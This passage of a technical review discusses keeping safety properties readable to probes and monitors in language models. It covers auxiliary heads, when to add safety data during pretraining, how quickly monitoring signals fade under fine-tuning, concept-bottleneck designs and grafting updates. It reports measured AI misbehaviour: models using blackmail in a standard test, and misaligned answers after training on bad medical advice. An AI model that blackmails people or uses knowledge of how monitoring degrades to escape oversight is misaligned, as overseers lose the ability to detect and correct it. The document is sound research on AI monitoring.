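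A developer who trains on a probe's score can reserve other probes for testing, as Wehner and Fritz did. But in the harmfulness experiments the damage spread widely across layers, so a second probe for the same property may fail along with the first. For behaviour visible in the text, a more independent check is to have people or a separate model read the answers. For hidden behaviour, developers can build test cases where they know the truth, as in the file and chess experiments, and keep those cases out of training.

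## Building the signal in early compared with adding it later

Training a model to keep a property readable can start during pretraining, during fine-tuning or after fine-tuning. A developer who has already fine-tuned a model has only the last option, unless they go back to the earlier model and fine-tune it again. That is worthwhile only if starting early works much better, and the evidence on whether it does is mostly indirect.

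### What a fair comparison needs

To compare fairly when to add auxiliary heads that keep harmfulness readable, a developer could train four copies of one model on the same text, with the same fine-tuning. One copy would have the heads during pretraining, another during fine-tuning, and a third in a separate pass afterwards. The fourth, a control, would get the same amount of training without heads.

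The copies should also get the same number of labelled examples, which is difficult because pretraining is so much longer than fine-tuning. Heads trained on 600 billion tokens during pretraining get 12,000 times as much text as heads trained on 50 million tokens during fine-tuning. If the early copy did better, the reason might be the longer training and not the earlier start. There should also be two versions of the early copy, one that drops the heads before fine-tuning and one that keeps them.

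At the end, the developer would fit new probes on every copy, using the same number of labels for each, and compare each copy's required behaviour with the control's. Each copy needs several training runs because the signal Carmichael tracked in Pythia formed early in pretraining and later disappeared from some models.

No study appears to have met all these conditions. The closest is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which a model declines a harmful request. In some runs, harmful text also contained a special tag at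 random positions. After pretraining, all the models went through the same instruction tuning, which included some safety examples.

Linear probes on the last layer separated safe from unsafe web pages slightly better when the safety data had started earlier, and the advantage was larger with the tag. The tag probably helps because the model has to predict it like any other token. The output layer is linear, so the last activation must already separate harmful from harmless text for the model to give the tag the right probability. Training on the tag therefore has much the same effect as training an auxiliary head.

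But the models that started early also trained on more safety data. A model that started at the beginning had safety data in its training mix for 600 billion tokens, while one that started 60% of the way through had it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues note that more safety data did not consistently make the models behave more safely, so timing must matter too. That argument works for behaviour but not for the probes, which did improve as the amount of data grew.

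The best schedule for the probes differed from the best one for behaviour. With ordinary sampling, base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through training. Starting at the beginning worked best when the system used the tag as a monitor, discarding draft answers if the model predicted that the tag would come next. Even with this monitor, models whose safety data started at 20% or 60% resisted optimised attacks better.

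*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) makes a more closely matched comparison, but for a different training objective. It compares models trained from scratch to produce several tokens at once with ordinary models converted during the last 20% of training. Both kinds had the same data and compute in that last phase. The converted models recovered 0.15 to 0.28 fewer tokens per call, and their text prediction was no better. This favours an early start, but the models trained from scratch had also spent five times as long on the objective. Producing several tokens at once is also very different from keeping a property readable, so the result is only an analogy.

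### How quickly an added signal fades

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* directly tests what happens when training continues without the heads. Dingeto started with a Pythia-160M model in which RECAP, the auxiliary-head method described earlier, had made 64 words readable. Dingeto then fine-tuned this model, along with a control model that had never had heads, for 2,000 steps on 131 million tokens of web text, using only the language-modelling loss.

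The table shows results from new probes fitted at each step, with the control's results in brackets. Two columns give the AUROC for detecting whether a word had occurred, one for each group of target words. The last column gives the accuracy of identifying the word eight tokens back.

| Fine-tuning step | Word group A | Word group B | Word eight tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 (0.768) | 0.992 (0.796) | 0.991 (0.115) |
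| 250 | 0.827 (0.769) | 0.849 (0.795) | 0.320 (0.151) |
| 1,000 | 0.806 (0.771) | 0.823 (0.795) | 0.180 (0.118) |
| 2,000 | 0.789 (0.770) | 0.812 (0.793) | 0.169 (0.136) |
| 2,000, with heads every tenth step | 0.849 | 0.900 | 0.891 |

For group A, RECAP's initial gain over the control was 0.215 (0.983 compared with 0.768). After 250 steps, 0.058 of that gain (27%) remained, and after 2,000 steps, 0.019 (9%) remained. For group B, 28% of the gain remained after 250 steps and 10% after 2,000. For accuracy on the word eight tokens back, the corresponding figures were 19% and 4%.

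The probes were new at each step, so drift can't explain these losses. The information had become harder to read at that layer. Words that no head had targeted stayed at about 0.80 throughout, so the fine-tuning did no general damage. The change of text didn't cause the losses either, because the results after 2,000 steps were almost the same (0.790, 0.811 and 0.151) when Dingeto fine-tuned on unseen text of the kind used to train the signal.

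The first 250 steps covered about 16 million tokens, about as many as a company would use to fine-tune a model for three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. These steps used about 3% as many tokens as RECAP's training, which took 500 million, but removed nearly three-quarters of the gain for both word groups.

The signal probably faded so fast because the model hardly used it. By contrast, the harmfulness signal in Duan's benchmark was still readable after LoRA fine-tuning. A signal the model needs for its own task, such as deciding what to refuse, may therefore last longer than Dingeto's word lists.

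Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much more of the gain. After 2,000 steps, the model kept about 37% of the gain for group A, 55% for group B and 86% for the word eight tokens back. These results had been roughly stable since step 250. This is good evidence for applying the head loss at least some of the time during fine-tuning. Group A still lost more than 60% of its gain, so some properties may need the head loss more often. Each result comes from one run, and Dingeto did not measure how much the occasional head steps worsened the model's text prediction.

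Dingeto concludes that maintaining the signal is better than restoring it later, because RECAP works slowly. After 400 steps of the original training, the head for the word eight tokens back still performed close to chance. This suggests that a short repair after fine-tuning would fail, but it doesn't show that a later pass would do worse than an early one of the same length. To test that, Dingeto would have had to fine-tune the control first, train it with heads for another 500 million tokens, and compare it with a model that had the heads first and kept them through fine-tuning.

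The signal in this experiment was itself added late, since Pythia had already finished pretraining when RECAP began. Building the signal in early would also take nearly the same number of head steps as adding it later. At the batch size used here, 500 million tokens is about 7,600 steps, and keeping the signal through 2,000 steps of fine-tuning adds only 200 head steps.

A better argument for building the signal before fine-tuning is that the fine-tuning that teaches the required behaviour then comes last and can repair any damage the heads did. If the heads are added afterwards, the required behaviour has to survive 500 million tokens of further training, and the developer has to rely on a KL anchor to protect it. This argument seems plausible, but Dingeto's models had no required behaviour to test it on.

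### Models built around named concepts

Some models, such as Steerling-8B, are designed to have readable properties. One such design uses a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, such as "sports" or "overpriced", and the model makes its predictions from those units. Language models of this kind also have unnamed units for information the named concepts leave out. A developer can monitor a named concept by reading its unit, without fitting a probe. Researchers have both converted existing models to this design and trained new ones from scratch.

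Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, converted Llama3-8B using four sets of labelled text, and the labels, such as news topics, served as the concepts. They also trained the model's unnamed units so that a linear classifier couldn't detect the concepts in them, to keep the model from bypassing the units named after concepts. The converted model recognised the concepts about as accurately as an ordinary fine-tuned Llama.

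The conversion harmed the model's writing more. Sun and colleagues used the original Llama3-8B to measure the perplexity of text from both models, where lower is better. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0 for the converted model and 6.6 for the ordinary one. They consider such differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500, but a doubling matters to a company that needs good writing. Without the training that hides concepts from the unnamed units, perplexity was still 12.4, so most of the increase on Yelp came from other parts of the conversion.

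Conversion can also fail. *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* (2026) reports an attempt to turn SmolLM2-360M into a Backpack, a design that builds predictions from vectors for the different senses of each word. The converted model lost much of its ability to predict text, even when the researchers kept the original layers fixed and trained only the new parts. A practical number of sense vectors could not represent all the activations the original model used. Adding the sense vectors to the existing activation, instead of replacing it, avoids this problem. The senses have no names, so a Backpack isn't a concept monitor, but the same approach may help when adding concepts to a finished model.

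Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, trained models of protein sequences from scratch with 718 concepts. For comparison, they trained two other kinds of model on the same data. Both received the concept values as input, and one also learned to predict them. Madsen and colleagues, whose Steerling-8B also learned its concepts from scratch, trained smaller models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of compute. They found that the layer's performance penalty did not grow with scale. However, the smallest models are a poor guide to Steerling-8B, because the concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B.

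| Model | When it learned the concepts | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Sun and colleagues | After pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B | Concept accuracy within 0.6 points; perplexity of its text from 9% lower to 97% higher |
| Protein models, Ismail and colleagues | From scratch | Models given the concepts as input | Perplexity similar at 24 million parameters, 17–22% higher at 150 million |
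| Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues | From scratch | Six open base models, most with far more training | Average benchmark score of 51.6, against 57.8 |

These results can't show whether early or late training reduces performance less, because each row has a different task and a different kind of comparison. Madsen and colleagues state that such constraints work best during pretraining, but they did not test this by converting an ordinary model. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6 on another set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4 for five similar models. Madsen and colleagues had no eight-billion-parameter model without concepts to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of that gap, if any, is due to the concept layer.

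Madsen and colleagues kept the concept losses on through instruction tuning. The share of each prediction that came from the concept layer rose from 87.6% to 89.3%, but the named and unnamed parts became less distinct, and the measure of their overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86. This fits Dingeto's finding that continued supervision preserves a signal, but the support is weak because Madsen and colleagues did not test a version that dropped the losses.

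Steerling also learned to respond better to steering late in its training. After pretraining, it often failed to respond when the researchers pushed its activations towards a concept, and about a third of the concepts they tried never became active. They added four phases of steering training, 90 steps each, to a later stage. In a matched test, these phases improved the quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 on a two-point scale and barely changed the benchmark scores. So a late addition can take little training when the model already represents the concepts.

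### Moving an early change into a later model

Even if early training proves better, a developer may not have to repeat the fine-tuning to benefit from it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested a shortcut called grafting. They trained an update $\Delta$ on a pretrained model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, then added it to the same model after post-training, with weights $\theta_{\text{post}}$:

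$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The right-hand side is the early training followed by the changes from post-training. It is an approximation because post-training might have changed the weights differently if it had started from the updated model.

Their updates install beliefs and behaviours, not monitoring signals. For example, they trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents that describe a model with an unusual concern for animal welfare. They compared grafting with the usual method of training the post-trained model directly on the same documents. Both methods made the model believe in the invented companies and products in the documents, but direct training also made it believe in unrelated things that don't exist. Averaged over this behaviour and three others, the gap between the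 model's belief in real things and in made-up ones fell from 87 points to 31 with direct training, but only to 70 with grafting.

Grafting also did less harm to existing probes. Nutter and colleagues fitted linear truth probes on the unmodified model and used them to separate real things from fictional ones. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75 after grafting and to 0.65 after direct training. On Llama-3.3-70B, neither method harmed the probes much, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82.

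Grafted models showed the intended behaviour less strongly, especially on Llama, which may explain part of their advantage. But in a test with false facts, Nutter and colleagues compared the grafted model with an earlier stage of direct training that had installed the beliefs about equally well. The grafted model still scored higher on general capabilities, with 78 compared with 66 for direct training. The unmodified model scored 79.

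One of their experiments is close to a fair comparison of early and late training, though it measured a behaviour rather than a readable signal. They trained Qwen3-14B on the animal-welfare documents either before or after instruction tuning. The control used ordinary text instead.

| Training on the documents | Strength of the behaviour (0–100) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 29 | 82% |
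| Before instruction tuning | 46 | 92% |
| After instruction tuning | 66 | 3% |
| Grafted | 72 | 65% |

Late training had a stronger effect than early training but nearly destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but also weakened the behaviour.

Early changes also faded during later training, as Dingeto's signal did. Nutter and colleagues evaluated a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about how an AI should behave. Before instruction tuning, this model never used blackmail in a standard test, while a control did so 19% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 31.5% for the model trained on the documents and 37% for the control. Applying the early update to the fine-tuned control lowered its rate to 1.2%.

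A developer could try the same approach with a monitoring signal, though nobody seems to have done so. They would train an adapter and auxiliary heads on the earlier model, add the adapter to the fine-tuned model, and fit new probes to the combined model. This would avoid exposing the signal to fine-tuning, or the required behaviour to a long period of training afterwards.

The choice of earlier model would probably matter. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters at several stages of OLMo-3-32B's development and added each one to the final chat model. They then measured how firmly the model preferred one item to another when asked to choose. The chat model scored 61 without an adapter, 63 with one trained before instruction tuning, and 32 to 44 with those trained at later stages. A company that has fine-tuned a finished chat model should therefore try training the monitoring adapter on the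 original base model, if it is available, instead of on the chat model.

Grafting transferred less well when the training examples were conversations, so chat data may cause a further problem. Direct training on bad medical advice made 15% of Qwen3-14B's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, while the grafted update had almost no effect at normal strength. It matched direct training only when Nutter and colleagues multiplied it by three. A monitoring adapter trained on conversations might need similar scaling, and the developer would have to retest the required behaviour at each strength.
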